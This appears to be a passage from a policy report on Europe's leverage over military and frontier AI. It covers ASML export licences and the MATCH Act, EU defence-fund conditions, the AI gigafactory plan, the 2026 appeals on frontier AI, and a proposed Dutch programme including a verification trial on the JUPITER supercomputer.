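### Can the Brussels effect reach armies?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without treaties. A manufacturer that has to meet a strict European standard often applies it worldwide, because one production line is cheaper than two. The effect depends on a market too valuable for companies to give up and a product that is hard to split into European and non-European versions.

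A developer usually runs its main safety tests on a base model once, before making different versions for different customers, and it protects the same weights from theft, whoever uses the model. An army that adapts a commercial model therefore benefits from any testing or security measures that European law prompted, which could prevent some accidents.

Military use of the model is much easier to separate from the product sold in Europe. The developer can fine-tune a military version cheaply, and the Pentagon doesn't need access to the European market. Other countries' laws show no sign of closing this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found military exclusions comparable to the EU's across its sample. It left defence rules out of its comparison because governments often don't publish them, so some armies may have stricter rules than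 outsiders can see.

A developer's contract can restrict uses of a model that the AI Act does not cover. Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. But a company can change its terms, and the Pentagon can turn to a supplier with fewer restrictions. Contracts offer even less protection when the PLA adapts a model whose weights it has downloaded.

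### ASML and the Dutch licence

Europe has more direct leverage over the hardware. Chip factories use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or longer, so a factory has to expose a layer several times to draw equally fine lines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make essential parts of the EUV machines. Zeiss supplies the mirrors, and Trumpf supplies the lasers that turn droplets of tin into light-emitting plasma.

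ASML is still the only seller of EUV machines and says it has never shipped one to China. EFE's *El tira y afloja entre China y Trump arrastra a ASML* reports that the Dutch government held up an export licence in 2019 under pressure from the first Trump administration. But China has more than 300 other ASML machines, which companies such as SMIC and Huawei depend on, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

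An EU regulation lists the dual-use goods that need an export licence, largely following the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries. Exporters apply to their own national governments, so the Dutch government decides on ASML's machines, and the Commission can't promise China or the United States a licence. Governments can also add national controls, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Germany has little formal say over ASML's exports, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML within the EU, where most dual-use goods move without a licence.

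An April 2026 bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on DUV machines, including on servicing those already in China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to the machines. In November, according to *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026), lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual defence legislation. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that his country would "not simply be told what to do" and would ask Washington not to enforce the law.

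The Dutch government prefers to judge export licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). Its resistance to strict U.S. rules may not last. *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, from the London think tank RUSI, notes that the Netherlands has repeatedly tightened its controls after American pressure.

### What Europe could ask for

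Refusing to sell China more DUV machines would have little effect soon, because the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. Ending maintenance would have more effect. IO+ reports that without ASML's servicing, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. That is too slow to stop a banned training run that could finish within two months. But ASML can withdraw its engineers at any time, so continued servicing could be a reward for China keeping a long-term commitment.

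China's commitment would have to be modest, because Beijing already receives the servicing and would see a new condition as a threat. In return for a written assurance of continued servicing, China might agree to warn European governments of AI incidents that affect their networks. It might also clarify whether its proposed ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons covers jammed drones. It would be very unlikely to accept a limit on its frontier models. EUV machines might secure a much bigger concession, but selling them would give away most of the American lead in hardware, and Europe couldn't take them back.

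The United States may be the easier partner. Congress wants Dutch cooperation on servicing, and the Dutch government could ask for something in return, such as secure supplies of AI chips or a promise to pass on any warnings about European networks from the incident channel. It would need to ask soon. Once the MATCH Act was law, American officials could try to impose that cooperation, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from the company's San Diego subsidiary.

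In theory, Europe could slow both countries by withholding new EUV machines from TSMC and the other chipmakers that supply American companies. But the installed machines would keep working for years, Europe needs the same chips, and the United States could stop supplying the machines' light sources. No European government appears to have proposed this.

### Retaliation and substitution

ASML expects China to provide around a fifth of its sales in 2026, or about €9 billion. Its finance chief says a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The company could probably survive that, since it struggles to meet demand elsewhere.

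The greater danger is that Beijing would retaliate against other European companies. The EU depends on China for more than 80 per cent of many critical raw materials and for 90 per cent of some rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and missiles. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) announced a European corporation to buy and stockpile such materials, but building reserves will take time.

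The Netherlands has already experienced this kind of retaliation. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of Nexperia chips from its territory, and European carmakers warned that their production lines would stop. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months. Most of these chips were simple parts costing a few cents each, so a long interruption in rare earths could do far more damage.

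China also has reasons for caution. Every day the EU buys €1 billion more from China than it sells there, and von der Leyen argues that China needs the European market because its domestic demand is weak. Since each side could hurt the other, sweeping threats are less believable, and small, reversible ones are a better option.

The leverage ASML gives Europe will also weaken with time. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, warns that more restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the risk is real. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. China was working on such machines long before the MATCH Act, so the effort would continue even if the Dutch government held back from new restrictions. Europe probably has years rather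 than decades to use this leverage.

### Conditions on EU defence money

The regulation governing the European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for research and development from 2021 to 2027, is one of the few EU laws that restrict autonomous weapons. It bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack human targets.

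The wording is loose. A drone that hunts for air-defence launchers would probably qualify for funding because it attacks vehicles, even though it would kill the crew. A drone that attacks soldiers could qualify if its operator was able to control it, whether or not the operator did so in battle.

The rule also covers very little of what Europe spends on defence. EU members' defence budgets came to an estimated €381 billion in 2025, and the fund provides about €1 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent of that. Governments can spend their own money on weapons that are ineligible for the fund. SAFE, an EU scheme from 2025 that lends up to €150 billion for arms, including drones and military AI, has conditions that mainly cover where the weapons come from. At least 65 per cent of the cost of a product's components must come from the EU, Ukraine or a few neighbouring countries.

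Rearmament makes stricter conditions less likely. Von der Leyen says European defence spending has risen by almost 80 per cent in five years, or about 12 per cent a year. After inflation, that is probably not far below Wallace's threshold for an arms race, although Europe is arming mainly against Russia. Governments that have just left the landmine treaty are very unlikely to accept an EU rule that would make their drones unusable whenever Russia jams the radio link.

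They might accept a condition that weakens them less on the battlefield. The EU could make funding for a new drone conditional on its designers building in Mittelsteadt's checkpoint for firing commands and a tamper-evident log of every strike. European armies would learn more about their own mistakes, and negotiators would have working examples of equipment that a treaty with China and the United States might require. Neither country would be obliged to copy the European equipment.

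### Thirty billion euros for seven gigafactories

Europe would have more freedom to use these levers if it relied less on American technology. The EU depends on other countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), published by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw its best model, European companies that had built their products on it would suffer first. A dispute over ASML could also put Europe's supply of Nvidia chips at risk.

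Von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November that Europe planned to invest €30 billion in seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models, according to Global Times' *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026). The Commission had already announced the same sum in July. The EU and its members would provide up to €10 billion, which the Commission hopes will attract another €20 billion from private investors. *欧盟委员会主席：计划斥资300亿欧元在欧洲建设七座人工智能超级工厂* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that von der Leyen put the total investment needed for technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more.

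Very little of the €30 billion is certain. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026), the EU can contribute up to €100 million to each of four medium-sized sites and €200 million to each of three large ones in the first phase, or €1 billion in total. In the second phase, it can add up to €400 million per medium-sized site and €800 million per large one, or €4 billion in total. Only the first billion is a firm commitment, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Most of the public money depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

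The AI gigafactory project is also late. The Commission received 77 expressions of interest, but no consortium had submitted a bid by 22 October, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the latest delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts. Bids for the medium-sized sites are now due on 4 February 2027. The deadline for the large sites has moved from 12 November to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

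If every site opens, the seven gigafactories will have at least 600,000 advanced chips, with 75,000 at each medium-sized site and 100,000 at each large one. They are unlikely to start operating before late 2028. If global capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, the world will have around 720 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. Even if each European chip matched ten H100s, the gigafactories would then have less than 1 per cent of the total. American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, about 20 times the whole European package, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026).

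The chips would also come from abroad. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, after a trade deal with the United States. European ownership would make it harder for an American cloud provider to cut off customers, but the US government could still block further chip deliveries.

Von der Leyen no longer presents a European frontier model as essential. In September she said that Europe could get the most value from the technology without developing it, for example by using AI in factories and hospitals. She also announced plans to invite the leading American laboratories to discuss the risks. Nicole Lemke of interface, a European think tank, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race to build the biggest models but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware.

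The AI Act gives Europe a good reason to pay for technical expertise. The Commission has the right to inspect an American frontier model, but it needs engineers who can find a dangerous capability that the developer missed or hid. Testing takes far less compute than training. If the Commission reserved even a small part of one AI gigafactory for its evaluators and paid them enough to turn down jobs at the laboratories, it could check developers' safety claims without building a rival model.

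## European diplomacy and its limits

European leaders have also tried to influence the race through diplomacy. In 2026 they launched two international appeals on frontier AI, called for strong rules on autonomous weapons and devoted a summit to AI. These efforts have not yet changed what the United States or China builds. The two powers rarely consult Europe on AI, and European governments often disagree about who should speak for Europe.

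### Who speaks for Europe

Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU can't tell the Polish army which drones to buy, or promise China that European officers will approve every strike. In trade, by contrast, the Commission negotiates for all 27 members. In foreign policy, the members can take a common position, but normally only if they are unanimous. A government that dislikes a decision can abstain and let the others go ahead, unless the abstainers make up at least a third of the members with at least a third of the EU's population.

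A single government can easily block a common EU position. Greece blocked an EU statement at the UN on human rights in China in 2017, and Hungary blocked one on Hong Kong in 2021. If each of the 27 governments had a 3 per cent chance of objecting to a statement on military AI, to use an invented figure, the chance that none would object is 0.97^27, or about 44 per cent. Real objections are not independent, but a power that wants to prevent a common position needs to win over only one government.

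The firmest commitment on AI between the United States and China is to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The EU itself does not make that decision for any country. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and Britain, which also has them, left the EU in 2020.

### Two appeals in seven weeks

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, which Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney attended, von der Leyen backed the call to pace frontier AI. She also promised that the EU would work with Canada and Britain on evaluating models and on verification. The Commission can do much of this work on civilian models without the approval of the 27 member governments.

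Five days later Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched a broader appeal at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

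The Call's request to "explore" an institution is modest. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory. It also does not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, so the text von der Leyen signed was milder than her own speech.

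The 22 names on the launch list represent 20 countries and the Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Eight of the countries are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 19 EU members, including Italy and Poland, were not on the list.

Reports differ on whether France signed the Call. France is not on the launch list, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) named it among the absent powers a day later. France may have joined since, as the Call remained open for endorsement, but the confusion more likely comes from a second appeal, which France organised.

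On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. It produced the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed. Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but Google and Meta did not. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Evaluators' non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes.

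Bessent took part in the meeting, so the American who negotiates with Beijing on AI at least heard the proposals. The British and Japanese prime ministers also took part, but neither country signed. The EU had no official representative there, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

The Paris call is probably more useful than the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, although fewer governments signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic can change how they test and report without waiting for a treaty, while most countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal have no frontier developer.

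AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, considers this kind of diplomacy a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while authorities could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking. He argues that the recklessness would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. He is right that enforcing existing law would be faster. The AI Act may not cover an accident during a test of an unreleased model, but laws against hacking could, although prosecutors might have to prove intent. However, neither gives the United States and China any assurance about each other.

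### Geneva and San Francisco

At the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, the EU called for an ambitious mandate. As an observer, it could speak but had no part in the consensus, and its member governments negotiated for themselves. Some wanted a binding protocol more than others, but all could support the word "ambitious", probably because it left open whether the rules should be binding.

The United States wanted Europe's help in protecting its supply chains at the same time as the EU was asking for limits on weapons. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition founded in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of everything AI requires, from minerals to chips. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, signed its non-binding founding declaration for the EU in June 2026, alongside Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia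 do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Critics saw this as surrender, and a commentary in infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* describes the EU as a technological periphery of Washington.

In November the United States proposed turning the coalition into a wider pact on economic security. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible restrictions on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). These objections are reasonable. Signatories of the new text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), agree to protect "sensitive technologies", including software, materials and knowledge, from "undue access, influence, or control". An American company could argue that an EU request to inspect its source code is undue access.

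Ten countries signed this San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, none of them in the EU. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign a week later, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. By early December there seemed to be no public record that they had. The EU therefore belongs to the coalition under its June terms, but apparently has not yet accepted the November ones.

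| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris call, 9 November | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Signed | Did not take part | Did not sign on the day |
| Germany | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign on the day |
| France | Did not sign at launch | Signed | Did not sign on the day |
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Did not sign on the day |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign at launch | Took part but did not sign | Signed |
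| United States | Did not sign at launch | Took part but did not sign | Signed |
| China | Did not sign at launch | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Germany, France and Britain each signed a different one of the three texts when it appeared. An American or Chinese official could easily conclude that Europe has no common position on AI.

### The AI summit in Dublin

EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for what was supposed to be the first European Council devoted to AI. Six days later, Trump and Xi would discuss military AI in Shenzhen. Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, had invited Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns about AI's dangers.

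IrishCentral's *EU leaders in Dublin wrestle with who speaks for Europe* reports that two American envoys had arrived from Moscow the night before to brief Volodymyr Zelenskyy on peace talks. The leaders then spent most of the day deciding who should represent Europe in those talks. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, had pressed for a decision. Luxembourg's prime minister suggested Costa, while Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, considered herself the best choice. According to Notizie.it's *Ue, team per i negoziati di pace in Ucraina*, they settled on a team of national security officials from Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Poland, with one representative each from the Commission and the European Council.

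The leaders discussed AI, mainly over lunch. They covered investment, elections, cybersecurity and international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Their main decision on AI was to return to it on 5 February 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports. Danijela Nandiová, an analyst quoted in TASR's *Diskusie o Ukrajine zatienili na summite EÚ tému umelej inteligencie*, said that the Irish hosts had kept AI on the agenda formally but not politically. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had a request for Trump before Shenzhen about Ukraine rather than AI. He wanted no surprises on Ukraine from Trump's planned meeting there with Vladimir Putin.

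Europeans can quickly form a team when a war is nearby and Washington is willing to include them. Jared Kushner, one of the envoys, told reporters that a Ukraine deal was impossible without Europe. No American official appears to have said the same about an AI deal with China.

### Does Europe have any cards?

Alicia Garcia Herrero, the Natixis economist, thinks Europe has neither a place in the talks nor any leverage. Events in June support her view. The Trump administration forced Anthropic's latest models offline to comply with export controls, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction. A few days later he hosted the G7 summit, where leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, as iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports. Governments that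 are asking for access to American models are badly placed to demand that the developers slow down.

Others think countries without frontier models can still shape standards, host talks and supply experts in verification. Costa says Europe's experience with the AI Act allows it to influence international standards, and he wants to work through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Stubb would like an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but told Politico that options should stay open because some people would reject anything under the UN. Støre prefers the G7 and G20 because they are more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute and plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs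 the G20 in 2027.

The G20 is probably the best of these forums because the United States and China both belong to it. But Helberg told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to AI, and presented Pax Silica as an American alternative to the UN's digital agreements. Europeans would therefore be seeking to set standards in forums that the US government is trying to bypass.

### The Iran deal

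Europe started the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In October 2003, when the Bush administration refused to talk to Tehran, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew there and persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. The arrangement had collapsed by 2006, but the three countries kept negotiating until the United States, Russia and China joined them. The EU's foreign policy chief coordinated the talks and later the commission that oversaw the deal.

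Europe also had economic leverage over Iran. It bought about a fifth of Iran's oil exports until it imposed an embargo in 2012. The embargo and American sanctions together cut those exports by roughly half. But the breakthrough in the nuclear talks also required secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in Oman, in which Europeans took no part.

When Trump pulled the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Europe couldn't save it. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to help their businesses trade with Iran despite American sanctions. The company completed one transaction, in 2020, before the three governments closed it. Large European firms had already left Iran because they valued the American market more.

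The Iran case gives only limited support to the optimists. Europe helped because Washington and Tehran were not talking and because Iran needed European customers. Washington and Beijing already talk to each other, and both are much stronger than Iran was. If their dialogue broke down, perhaps over chips, Europe could still carry proposals between them, but it could not preserve an agreement after one of them had left.

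### Swedish seismologists

Verification experts had a more lasting influence on the nuclear test ban. In 1976 Sweden proposed what became the Group of Scientific Experts, which Daley uses as a model for testing AI verification. Swedish scientists chaired the group throughout. During the Cold War, neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to rely on the other's seismic records. Sweden was neutral, had no nuclear weapons and could record explosions in both countries from its own observatory. In 1984 the group organised a trial in which 37 countries exchanged data for two months.

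The experts' work made a treaty easier to conclude but did not make governments want one. The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban only in 1996, after the Cold War had ended. The United States and China signed it but have never ratified it, and it is still not in force. Nevertheless, the monitoring network that grew out of those trials has recorded every North Korean nuclear test.

Europeans could do similar work on AI, but they would find it harder to look impartial. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, the EU is a member of Pax Silica, and the Netherlands restricts what ASML sells to China. A Chinese official might reasonably regard a European trial as effectively American. The organisers would need a partner outside these alliances, such as South Africa or Kazakhstan, both of which signed the Call for Control.

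Hosting talks does not by itself give a country much influence over them. In 1986, Sweden and 34 other countries meeting in Stockholm agreed on inspections of military manoeuvres in Europe, which the Soviet Union had long resisted. In July 2025, Bessent and He Lifeng held trade talks in Stockholm, after rounds in Geneva and London and before another in Madrid. The AI dialogue grew out of these trade talks, and none of the four host countries takes part in it.

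Garcia Herrero is therefore right about the current talks. But the Swedish seismologists didn't take part in the most important Cold War negotiations either. They produced something that both sides could use later, and a European government could try to do the same with AI.

### Two years for a Dutch government

The Netherlands is well placed to try, because it signed both appeals and decides on ASML's licences. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, missed the Dublin summit because of political trouble at home, so the government should begin with steps that officials could continue under a successor. The dates below are suggestions.

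| Step | Period | Who has to agree | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared format for incident reports | January to June 2027 | The Commission and the signatories of the Paris call | Governments learn of a serious incident from the press before any company files a report |
| A verification trial in a European data centre | July 2027 to March 2028 | Germany, as host, and the owners of the computer | Inspectors miss a hidden run, or neither Washington nor Beijing sends an engineer to watch |
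| A French and British pledge on nuclear control | April to September 2028 | Paris and London | Neither Washington nor Beijing puts the same sentence in a text of its own |
| Licensing as leverage | From October 2028 | The Dutch cabinet, with promises of support from other EU members | China retaliates, or the United States imposes its own rules, before the Dutch have obtained any commitment |

An incident format would require little more than the time of a few officials. Both appeals already include a request for shared reporting, and the Commission receives reports from developers under the AI Act. The form could cover the same facts as an urgent message on the incident channel. It would also need a reference number, so that three governments with reports of the same incident don't count it as three. The Dutch could first send ten fictional cases to each company to see whether the companies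 all rate the same cases as serious. The form should be available in English and Chinese. Chinese state media have called for a shared scale of AI risks, so Beijing might adopt parts of the form even if it never joins the scheme.

For the verification trial, the Dutch could ask Germany for time on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. On some days, one team would secretly use 1 per cent of the chips, or 240, for a forbidden training run. Another team would try to identify those days from records that a real treaty might make available. If the inspectors caught only 90 per cent of such runs, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding 29 in a row (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). Finding all 29 would therefore be good evidence that they can do better than 90 per cent. The hidden runs would use

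29 × 240 × 24 ≈ 167,000 chip-hours,

which would cost about €500,000 at an assumed €3 an hour. The teams would also need days without a hidden run, to count false alarms.

American and Chinese engineers could help to design the test and watch it. Using a civilian computer would mean that no government had to open a military site. The trial would not cover undeclared data centres, and a public supercomputer is easier to inspect than a company's. But Washington and Beijing would learn how much information the method requires, which they need to know before either lets the other's inspectors in.

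The EU has no role in the third step. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. This goes further than what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, because "informing" covers the warnings and advice that leaders receive. France and Britain could offer to repeat the pledge jointly with the United States and China, and to publish how they apply it. They might add, for example, that a person always checks an AI-generated warning against data from a second source.

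Such a pledge would require France and Britain to give up very little, but China may ask for more. In 2024 it proposed that the nuclear powers promise each other never to use nuclear weapons first, which France, Britain and the United States refuse to do. The pledge has a chance only if Beijing agrees to keep it separate from the no-first-use proposal. Time is also short, because Americans elect a new president in November 2028, and the winner may not feel bound by a statement from Trump's last months.

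The Dutch should leave licensing until last, because the other steps can fail without doing much harm. They could offer China continued servicing of its ASML machines in return for incident warnings and, if the trial in Jülich went well, for hosting a second trial. They would have to tell Washington before making the offer, since Congress wants the servicing to end.

If China retaliated, the Netherlands would need help quickly. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which the EU adopted in 2023, the Commission can restrict a country's access to the European market if member states find that the country is applying economic pressure. That finding needs the votes of fifteen of the 27 members, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The investigation and vote could take about six months, and in the Nexperia dispute the Dutch government gave way in less than two months. European manufacturers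 would therefore need to stockpile about six months' supply of magnets and simple chips before the Dutch made their offer.
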